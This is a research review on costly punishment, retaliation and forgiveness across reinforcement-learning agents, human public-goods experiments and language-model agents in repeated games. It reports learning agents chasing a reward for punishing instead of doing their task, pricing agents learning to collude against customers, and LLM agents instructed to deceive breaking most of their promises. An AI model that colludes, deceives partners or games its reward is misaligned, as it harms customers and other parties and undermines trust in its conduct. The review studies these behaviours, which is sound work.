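One test was a planting game with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often than ordinary learners and earned more on average, even after subtracting the penalties. The number of punishing hits was about the same as among ordinary learners, and in a cleaning game with a similar structure it was higher. The groups gained because agents directed their punishment at those who planted the wrong colour or planted nothing.

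Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. When the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who did not work, the classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the agents then punished anyone who switched. A berry is worth 1.5 points on average in an all-red or all-green field and 1 point in an all-blue one. These groups were therefore enforcing a rule that cut the average berry's value by a third, and an agent that planted red to raise it would have looked like an offender.

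Tang and colleagues compared their method with Vinitsky and colleagues' in the Coins game. Under Vinitsky and colleagues' method, both agents ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins. With only two agents, each one's "group" is the other. Once both punish everything, their classifiers predict disapproval of everything, so every further punishment earns the internal reward. Another method that rewards agents for punishing did worse than ordinary independent learners in three of the four games that Tang and colleagues tried, because agents pursued the reward for punishing and neglected the game. These results show that a reward for punishing can displace the work an agent was supposed to do.

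Tang and colleagues' own agents identify offences by the harm they suffer. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. It treats any action the network rates above an even share as a defection, and the fine rises with the rating. In a public goods game with partial contributions, players that gave nothing received the full fine, while those that gave 0.1 and 0.2 of their token received 79% and 70% of it, respectively. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, the group's reward in Coins fell from 24.6 to 0.01, so nearly all the benefit depended on punishing the right actions.

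This method needs no list of rules, but it treats harm as wrongdoing. That is reasonable in games where the harmful act is always the selfish one. In a market, a seller that loses a customer to a cheaper rival is also harmed, and an agent trained this way might fine the rival for competing.

### When offences become rare

Agents learn to punish from examples of offences, and successful deterrence removes those examples. Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their classifiers after 50 million steps because, when the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings peaked early and then collapsed. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. A classifier may forget that a behaviour is wrong once nobody does it any more, which lets the behaviour return. Or agents may still be hitting cooperators by accident, and with few real offenders left, the classifier learns from those accidents that cooperation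 deserves punishment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi found a similar problem when they compared direct punishment, in which players punish their own partners, with punishment by third parties. Early on, many agents in populations with direct punishment defected and punished cooperators. But with so many defectors around, the agents had plenty of chances to learn which players they benefited from punishing. Cooperation rose sharply around the 350th episode, and by then almost all punishment fell on defectors.

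Populations with third-party punishment began cooperating much sooner and ended up cooperating more, but they never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi think defectors disappeared before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators. This is a second way, besides the arithmetic of false alarms, for successful deterrence to increase the share of punishments that hit the innocent.

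With direct punishment, agents punished less as defectors became rarer, and some defection returned. When agents could not choose their partners, the population went through small cycles of free-riding and renewed punishment. Partner selection smoothed out these cycles and slightly raised cooperation.

Tang and colleagues designed an agent that punishes less often when punishment stops working. It divides the past into periods and counts those in which another agent's defections failed to fall. If that happened in four of the last ten periods, the agent punishes the next defection with a probability of 60%. A period with very few defections counts as a success, so effective deterrence doesn't make the agent less likely to punish. Against a program that always defected, the agent gradually stopped punishing and so avoided the losses it would have incurred by continuing.

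Giving up on punishment makes sense against an opponent that cannot learn, but it rewards an agent that keeps defecting through the early fines, since that agent would face fewer of them later. Tang and colleagues tested fixed programs and ordinary learners, none of them designed to outlast the fines. Among copies of the same agent, the adjustment made almost no difference because defections soon became rare anyway. The group's reward in Coins was 24.63 with it and 24.62 without it.

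The size of the fine mattered more. In their public goods game, five players each hold one token, and the game triples contributions and shares them equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token, losing 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a free-rider δ, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so any fine above 0.1 should deter free-riding. The simulated players needed a larger fine. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every price to the punisher tested, up to 1.4, while a fine of 0.2 did so only when the price was 0.4 or less.

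### Losses that the totals leave out

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, populations that combined direct and third-party punishment cooperated the most and reached that level fastest, but they ended with the lowest total reward. Populations that combined direct punishment with partner selection cooperated less but earned the highest total reward. Punishing a cooperator takes 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, a loss of 13 for the group, and populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make that mistake.

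Even these totals make punishment look better than it is. Punishing a defector reduces the group's reward by only 1 point because the simulation gives the punisher 12. The defector loses just 3 points, so the other 9 would have to come from outside the group. In Köster and colleagues' game, the 35-point bounty equals the offender's loss, so it could come from the offender, but the group still loses 20 points each time an agent uses the beam.

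Tang and colleagues report what agents earn from the game before subtracting fines and the reward agents give up to impose them. Higher scores mean that agents collected more coins or cleared more snow, but do not measure how much reward they lost to punishment. The researchers found that defections soon became rare, which suggests that these losses were eventually small.

In Harvest, envious agents greatly increased the number of apples the group gathered, but the group's total reward rose much less because each successful fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples. The group still did better than ordinary learners that stripped the orchard, though Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating grossly inefficient.

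Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and they used small networks trained from scratch in simple grid worlds. The 2026 study used the same approach, on boards of at most ten squares by ten, and Tang and colleagues name this as a limitation. None of the studies gave agents a punitive goal like DeepMind's. The closest was envy, which produced both the most wasteful enforcement and the clearest case of agents attacking an innocent party.

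### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

When agents deter one another from competing, they may harm people outside the game. For example, two sellers that both charge high prices are cooperating at their customers' expense. If one seller defects by undercutting the other, its rival can punish it by cutting its own price, which reduces both sellers' profits.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one cut its price, the other cut its own for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The pattern persisted when costs, demand and the number of sellers were changed. The agents seemed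 to have learned this limited and forgiving punishment by themselves, since nobody had supplied a punishment action, a bounty or a rule.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that sellers using grim trigger could never return to the high price after a deviation. Sellers that forgive can end a price war and keep overcharging their customers for longer, so forgiveness helps sustain cartels as well as protecting honest partners from feuds.

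Later work casts doubt on whether these price wars deter anything. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recreated the simulation, stopped the sellers from learning further, and disturbed their prices in different ways. In 914 of 1,024 pairs, the sellers returned to the same pricing pattern from every possible starting point. Forcing one seller to raise its price set off the same apparent retaliation as forcing it to undercut. A price rise gives the rival nothing to punish, so the fall and recovery in prices look more like two sellers following fixed rules back to their usual pattern than like punishment.

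The audit also found that undercutting would have been profitable, so the apparent punishment did not deter it. Prices stayed high because the sellers never tried undercutting. The finding that prices were high is well established, and customers pay those prices whatever the cause.

Other algorithms seem to learn some real deterrence. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a newer type of learner that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In 36% of simulations, the punishments it learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other cases where prices stayed high, a seller could typically have gained only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating. A learner could easily miss a gain that small, so high prices can persist with hardly any punishment.

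The cause of high prices matters for regulators. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes CURB, a method that targets the threat of punishment between sellers. It should work best on agents like Frick's 36%, and might have little effect on sellers that keep prices high because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. The same paper cites earlier simulations in which making it harder for sellers to observe one another only modestly weakened collusion.

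A regulator can also punish sellers directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which studies sellers built on language models, distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the harm to customers. A fixed fine gives a seller no reason to keep an overcharge small, because it expects the same fine for a large one.

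## Costly punishment in experiments with people

Simulated agents usually give up reward to punish others only if the researcher gives them a motive, such as a bounty or envy, but people come to experiments with motives of their own. Since the 1990s, economists have had volunteers play public goods games for real money and let them pay to reduce one another's earnings. Many do so even when they can't gain from it, and others contribute more as a result. It is much less certain that punishment leaves their groups richer.

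### Ten rounds in Zurich

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player public goods game for ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while the computer reshuffled the others after every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
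|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of the players contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it.

Players who began without the option to punish raised their contributions in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had spent a token on punishment, so the prospect of punishment alone had deterred free-riding.

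Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others in their group. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of that round's earnings. After being punished for holding back tokens, players in these groups raised their next contribution 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

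Players might punish because they hope to earn more from the same people later. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which 48 players never met anyone twice. These players punished free-riders about as heavily as players in the other sessions did, and some still punished in the last round.

Anger is the likely motive for punishing free-riders. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not taken part in the experiment to imagine meeting a free-rider who gave 2 francs when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. They rated their anger at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 when the others had given only 3 to 7 francs. They expected slightly more anger from others if they were the free-rider, which would help explain why contributions rose before anyone had punished. However, the anger was imagined, and none of the 33 had to pay to act on it.

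### Whether groups end up richer

Punishment raises a group's earnings only if it destroys less than the extra contributions create. In the first round in Zurich, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment moved ahead of those without it in round four, and reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds.

By the last round, the fixed groups were about 20% ahead. Their contributions alone would have put them 41% ahead, with 30.9 tokens per player instead of 21.9, so even then punishment destroyed about half of the gain from extra cooperation.

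Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested whether the gains would grow if people played for longer. Groups of three played for 10 or 50 rounds, and a player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) report in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* that punishment destroyed more than it gained for roughly the first ten rounds of the long games. After that, contributions stayed high and players rarely had to punish. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports that, over the whole game, players in groups with punishment earned 2.98 tokens a round more than those in groups without it.

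The last few rounds were less peaceful. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, players tried their luck or punished with impunity once they had no future left to protect.

That long-run gain may be fragile. Ambrus and Greiner ran a similar 50-round game in which players had to contribute either everything or nothing. Punishment at the same price raised earnings by only 0.86 tokens a round, a difference that could easily be chance with 19 groups in each condition. When each token spent on punishment removed 6 from the target, earnings rose by 2.65 tokens a round, a statistically significant gain. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) also varied how much a token of punishment removed, from 1 to 4 tokens, and found that more effective punishment produced higher contributions.

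A group can also gain while the members who punish earn less than the others. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues added a punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the players who earned the most rarely used it. Punishing may not have caused the lower earnings, since a player who keeps meeting cheats has more reason to punish and would earn less anyway. But the result suggests that the best response to a cheat was often to stop cooperating, which requires no extra payment.

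### Choosing to live with sanctions

People who dislike punishment could avoid it by joining a group that doesn't allow it. Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* describes an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) that gave 84 players this choice. Most initially preferred the group without sanctions, but the whole population gradually moved to the group with sanctions and cooperated strongly there.

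*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports an exact replication in seven laboratories with 1,008 players, twelve times as many as the original. In five of the laboratories, a majority of players joined groups with sanctions, and the result met every criterion set in advance. This strongly supports the original finding in most places, though not in all.

However, members of these groups could reward cooperators as well as punish defectors. People may have moved to them partly for the rewards, so the experiment is better evidence for combining rewards and punishment than for punishment alone.

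### Punishing the generous

Punishment can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others, and each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

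In every city, players punished those who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they were just as harsh towards people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. These are average contributions in eight of the cities.

| City | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
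| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When players could punish each other, they contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, players paid to punish but contributions did not rise significantly. Earlier comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation, which gave too favourable a picture of its effects.

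Misdirected punishment seems to do more harm than punishing free-riders does good. Among groups in the same city, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower, while an extra point aimed at free-riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that one misdirected point can undo the benefit of two or three aimed at free-riders.

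Revenge is the most likely explanation. Across the whole sample, players who had received more punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. Nobody knew who had punished them, so a free-rider seeking revenge had to guess, and the obvious guess was a high contributor. Fehr and Gächter had noticed the same behaviour in Zurich and called it "blind revenge". They pointed out that it may hit the wrong target, so it is also a case of misattribution.

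Herrmann and colleagues consider other motives too. Some players may enjoy doing better than others, and some may resent a generous person for making them look bad. A few may have punished contributors to get them to contribute even more, which would be less hostile than it looks.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Since all the players were students and each city had only one sample, these comparisons can't show what causes the differences. In later work by Fehr, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish. This suggests that letting people punish on their own behalf is part of the problem.

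### Punishment that invites a reply

In most of these experiments, the target of a punishment couldn't easily retaliate, because the punisher was anonymous and the round ended before anyone could respond. Outside the laboratory, people usually know who has punished them.

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, gave players one chance to punish those who had just punished them. The prospect of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In an earlier version of the study (Nikiforakis, 2004), contributions declined both in fixed groups and among strangers.

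In a similar game, however, Andrighetto and colleagues found that counter-punishment did not lower cooperation when they compared their results with earlier experiments. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not counter-punishment was possible. Talking may let people explain a punishment or agree on a rule before anybody breaks it.

A feud can't develop when players have only one chance to reply. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) removed that limit in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*. After each punishment, players saw who had punished whom and could punish again, so a round continued until they stopped or ran out of money. Players recognised the danger of feuds and mostly avoided starting them. However, the game lasted only ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment removed just 2 from the target.

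Engelmann and Nikiforakis followed it with a 30-round game in which each token spent on punishment took 3 from the punished player. Their 120 players were split into three conditions, each with ten groups of four. In one condition, nobody could punish. In the second, there was a single punishment stage, and players got new identification numbers every round. In the third, identities stayed fixed and players could retaliate without a set limit. The results below are from the second half of the game.

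| | Contribution | Punishment points per player per round | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | none | 22.67 |
| One stage, changing identities | 14.76 | 0.29 | 27.69 |
| Repeated stages, fixed identities | 12.53 | 0.80 | 24.34 |

Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Each extra token contributed creates only 0.6 tokens for the group, so a point has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens to make up for the loss. With repeated stages, the additional contributions were worth 4.8 tokens per player and punishment destroyed 3.2. The net gain of about 1.7 tokens was too small to distinguish from chance.

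Two of the ten groups did most of the punishing. Their feuds lasted many rounds and peaked between rounds 20 and 23. Punishment fell by about 70% from the first half of the game to the second when identities changed, compared with about 25% when they stayed fixed.

Ten groups are too few to estimate how common feuds are, and earnings did not differ significantly between the two punishment conditions. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who plans to run many agents, since a few long feuds can cancel out most of the other groups' gains. Feuds can also start late, so a short trial might miss them.

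In the same experiment, players punished free-riders less in the first stage when retaliation was possible. Ambrus and Greiner cite a study by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) in which players saw contributions clearly but had unreliable information about punishment. They punished each other more than players with reliable information did, which left the group worse off. Hiding punishment may therefore protect malicious players as well as honest enforcers from reprisals.

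### When the record is wrong

Ambrus and Greiner's main experiment tested what happens when players punish based on faulty information. In it, 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three. In half of the conditions, the computer had a 10% chance of reporting each contribution as a refusal. It never reported a refusal as a contribution. The players knew about these errors, which affected what they saw but not what they earned from the project.

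| | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| 1 token removes 3 | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| 1 token removes 6 | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With faulty records, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but left people poorer. The extra contributions were worth 2.8 tokens per player per round, while punishment destroyed 5.8. Earnings stabilized in the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably not have reversed the loss. The evidence for the loss is somewhat mixed, because it was statistically significant in a regression that controlled for trends over time but not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

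Stronger punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment by turning most free-riders into contributors. This left fewer real refusals, so a larger share of the reported refusals were false, as expected from the arithmetic of false alarms. About 29% of them were really contributions, compared with about 8% under ordinary punishment.

Punished contributors were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker for those who had received a false record, perhaps because they understood why the others had punished them, but it didn't disappear. Faulty records also made punishment less effective at getting free-riders to contribute, since a player who might be punished anyway has less reason to start.

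Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) used shorter games and varied how reliable the information was. According to Ambrus and Greiner, they also found that punishment can make people worse off when they can't be sure who contributed.

People can cope with errors by being slow to retaliate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes changed their moves. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after retaliating. This agrees with the formal models in which generous rules outperform strict ones.

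The players in this experiment could punish only by withholding cooperation. Someone who can inflict heavier losses has more reason to wait for a second offence, because a later return to cooperation won't restore what the target has lost.

### Outside the laboratory

Economists had to build the punishment stage into all these games. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment of free-riders raises cooperation in experiments, but he doubts that people often use it in ordinary life and argues that there is little evidence for its importance there. Communities that manage shared resources tend to rely on less burdensome methods and on relationships that people expect to continue.

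One reply to Guala's objection is that Western students are not the only people willing to punish. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* describes games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, and the patterns of punishment were consistent across these populations. But these were still games that researchers brought with them, so this is only a partial reply.

Fehr and Gächter give examples from ordinary life. During the 1979 oil crisis, American motorists fought with drivers who pushed into petrol queues, and one driver was shot dead. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate those who supported a rival union, and expelled them from football teams and choirs. The fights in petrol queues are a good example of costly private punishment. The miners' response fits Guala's account better, because when a whole community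 refuses to deal with someone, each member can give up little.

Punishment may also be rare because the threat of it works. In Ambrus and Greiner's games with accurate records, groups that started and ended with full contributions used no punishment. But this explanation is hard to test outside the laboratory, because a community that never needs to punish looks the same as one that never would.

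People may often want to punish but hold back because they fear reprisals. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a field experiment by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) in which the prospect of counter-punishment discouraged people from punishing strangers who broke social norms.

Researchers also disagree about whether bystanders want to punish at all. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* describes an experiment designed to avoid features of earlier studies that might have encouraged people to punish. Victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. Crockett and colleagues, however, found that observers often paid to punish even in secret. There is therefore stronger evidence that people want revenge for themselves than that they want to enforce rules for others.

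Groups often respond to these difficulties by letting only a few people punish, such as the police or the head of a firm. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the damage from feuds may explain why. Herrmann and colleagues likewise see antisocial punishment as a reason for modern states to discourage revenge and punish wrongdoers themselves. Their results also make it harder to argue that private punishment can replace weak courts, because people misused it most where the rule of law was weakest.

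### From people to artificial agents

The incentives in these games don't depend on who is playing. A program that withholds a token gains as much as a student who does, and a point of punishment destroys the same amount of earnings when a program assigns it. False records and feuds would therefore reduce the earnings of artificial agents in the same way. It is harder to predict how often and how severely the agents would punish, because that depends on motives that people and programs may not share.

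People punish in moderation. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, players in Boston spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Each point takes three times as much from the target as from the punisher, so an agent with a punitive goal that considered only the current round would assign no points if α were below 1/3 and all ten if α were above it, or more if the rules allowed.

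A small change in the punishment weight could therefore turn an agent that never punishes into one that always punishes as hard as it can. People's anger seems to make their punishment proportionate to the offence, but a fixed weight does not. The designer would have to add proportionality, for instance by making the agent place no value on the target's losses beyond a set amount.

Fear of reprisal would also work differently in AI agents. If the target answers a point with one of its own, each side loses 4 tokens, so someone who cares only about money has a good reason to avoid the exchange. An agent with a punitive goal values the exchange at −4 + 4α, so it is indifferent when the weight α is 1 and welcomes the exchange when α is higher. When α is lower, the agent would hold back only if it looked far enough ahead to expect the reply, and DeepMind's Sanctioning Agent simulates just one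 turn. Even a self-interested agent could therefore end up in feuds that most of the Melbourne students avoided.

An agent's lack of fear could also be useful. Counter-punishment undermined cooperation in Nikiforakis's experiment because honest players became afraid to punish. Free-riders couldn't intimidate an agent that isn't afraid, so it would go on enforcing the rules. But this helps only if the agent has identified the right target, because it would pursue an innocent one just as persistently.

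People get tired and their anger usually cools, but an agent's stored punishment weight stays the same unless someone has programmed it to decline. Artificial targets may also respond less to mild punishment. Ambrus and Greiner cite research by Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009) in which punishment encouraged cooperation only when it made people feel shame or guilt, and not when it made them angry. A program without those feelings would respond only to the loss itself, so a larger penalty might be needed to change its behaviour.

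The experiments whose results most favoured punishment also made it almost impossible to hold a grudge. Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order in which players appeared on the screen, so nobody could recognise a free-rider from the previous round, and Gächter, Renner and Sefton also hid identities between rounds. Players could therefore target an offender only in the round in which the offence happened. A permanent punitive goal is closer to Engelmann and Nikiforakis's condition with fixed identities and repeated retaliation, where punishment brought no reliable gain.

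## How language models punish and forgive

Most current AI agents run on a language model trained on human writing, which includes a good deal about revenge and forgiveness. A model may therefore retaliate, or decline to, before anyone gives it a punitive goal. Researchers have tested this by having models play the same games as people, usually without telling them how to treat cheaters.

In a typical experiment, a prompt gives the model the rules, the payoffs and a record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with a move. Each move is normally a separate request, so the model can respond to an earlier betrayal only if the prompt mentions it.

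### Rewards and punishments in groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent picked a group and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a shared project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either added 1 to another member's earnings or removed 3.

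| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. The Llama groups relied almost entirely on rewards and still contributed as much as people did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour positive interactions.

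The ratio makes the models look less punitive than they were, though. Llama's contributions alone would have given each player about 51 tokens a round, but players earned about 47. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must have destroyed the other 4, or roughly one punishment point per player per round. Llama's ratio is low because its agents gave so many rewards. In the single o3-mini run at the high setting, players earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

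Some models also had little to punish. No GPT-4o or Llama agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Most o1-mini agents did free-ride, but they usually chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ratios are a poor guide to the agents a company would deploy today.

### When the option to punish lowers contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in the four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with people in 16 cities. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models are all from one family and are small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

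*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found something similar across twelve small models from several developers. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the amount players could contribute. Agents bought punishment in nearly every run, and contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents spent the most on it. Agents running on two of the models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

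Much of the contrast with people comes from how players behave without punishment. People's contributions decline over the rounds, so there is plenty of free-riding to deter. Teo's models were still contributing between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round, and seven of the eleven models with full data in Bin Tareaf's study finished higher than they started. Punishing players who already contribute destroys tokens without preventing much free-riding.

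*Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which models started to free-ride. The contribution rate fell from 46% to zero over five rounds without punishment, but with punishment it rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though the agents punished only at the start. This is one run, chosen as an illustration, but it suggests that punishment can deter language models that would otherwise free-ride.

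Teo also found that at three of the six model sizes, high contributors received more punishment than low contributors, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors more. Revenge is the likely reason people punish high contributors, but it doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour. The punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it punished others in the next (correlations ran from −0.13 to 0.12). Models at two of the three sizes also punished high contributors in the first round, before there was any punishment to avenge.

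However, the experiment gave the agents little opportunity for revenge. They didn't know who had punished them, and the punishment prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions. If the agents saw nothing else at that stage, they had no record of being punished. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would treat a punisher they could identify.

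### Grudges between two players

Models look much less forgiving in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It remained reluctant to forgive when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game.

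This looks like grim trigger, but a player exploiting a harmless opponent would make the same moves. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points a round and defecting against a cooperator earned 10, so GPT-4 made 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, compared with the 72 it would have made by forgiving the program at once. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, the model defected in all ten rounds, which suggests exploitation.

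GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. Forgiving then lowered its score, so the model was not simply maximising points. The prompt had given it a reason to interpret the defection as a possible mistake, and people respond to this information in the same way.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports a similar mixture in three older models. They rarely defected first, but when an opponent mostly defected, they retaliated often and seldom returned to cooperation. People facing such opponents tend to defect from the start.

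Real accidents make this lack of forgiveness more damaging. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model, play 30 rounds in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. In one game where the agents did not communicate, one defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then took turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players typically do, although nobody had programmed them to use that strategy. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate, and both defected until the end.

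When agents with an ordinary prompt could not send messages, they returned to cooperation after mutual defection only 9% of the time. With messages, the rate rose to 22%, because a player could explain that a defection was accidental or announce that it would cooperate next. Deceptive agents can also use such messages to take advantage of others. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about a shared resource, a lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without.

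Models from different developers may also differ in how readily they forgive. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in seven tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude restored cooperation most readily after being exploited.

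This evidence is too limited to show lasting differences between the three companies' models. The researchers tested small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They included Claude in only one tournament and ran each main condition once.

### Responses to amends

Two studies from 2026 tested whether newer models stop retaliating when the other side makes amends. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro act as rival sellers. Each chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price for both. Two selfish sellers would produce 5 units each, but both would earn more if each produced 3.75. The agents lowered their output to that level within five rounds.

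In round 6, the researchers made one seller produce 5.625 units, the most profitable betrayal available. The other seller raised its output to 5. In round 7, the researchers made the first seller cut production to 2.5, giving up profit to its rival, and the other seller immediately returned to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues interpret the increase to 5 units as punishment. If so, the punishment was mild. A seller with a punitive goal would choose 5 units in reply to 5.625 if its punishment weight α were about 0.11, a ninth of the weight DeepMind gave its Diplomacy agent. But each seller had also produced 5 units before they began cooperating, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating.

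The prompt may also have encouraged the sellers to retaliate. In a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told agents to punish an opponent that exploited them, and the sellers may have had a similar instruction. The researchers also report that agents stopped punishing in the last round, reasoning that it had no further use. An agent would do this if it punished only to change its opponent's later behavior, but not if it held a grudge. The evidence for retaliation and forgiveness here comes from a single forced betrayal, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how often it does.

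Between August and October 2026, Ufeoshi and colleagues ran many more trials with four recent models. They told two copies of a model that one had just defected while the other cooperated, let both apologise, and asked each for its next move. In a second experiment, a player that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table shows how often the betrayed player cooperated next.

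| Model | After an apology in words | After an apology with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% (29 of 29) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 3% (1 of 30) |

The two columns come from separate experiments, and the first includes trials in which the prompt also described an earlier round, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of compensation.

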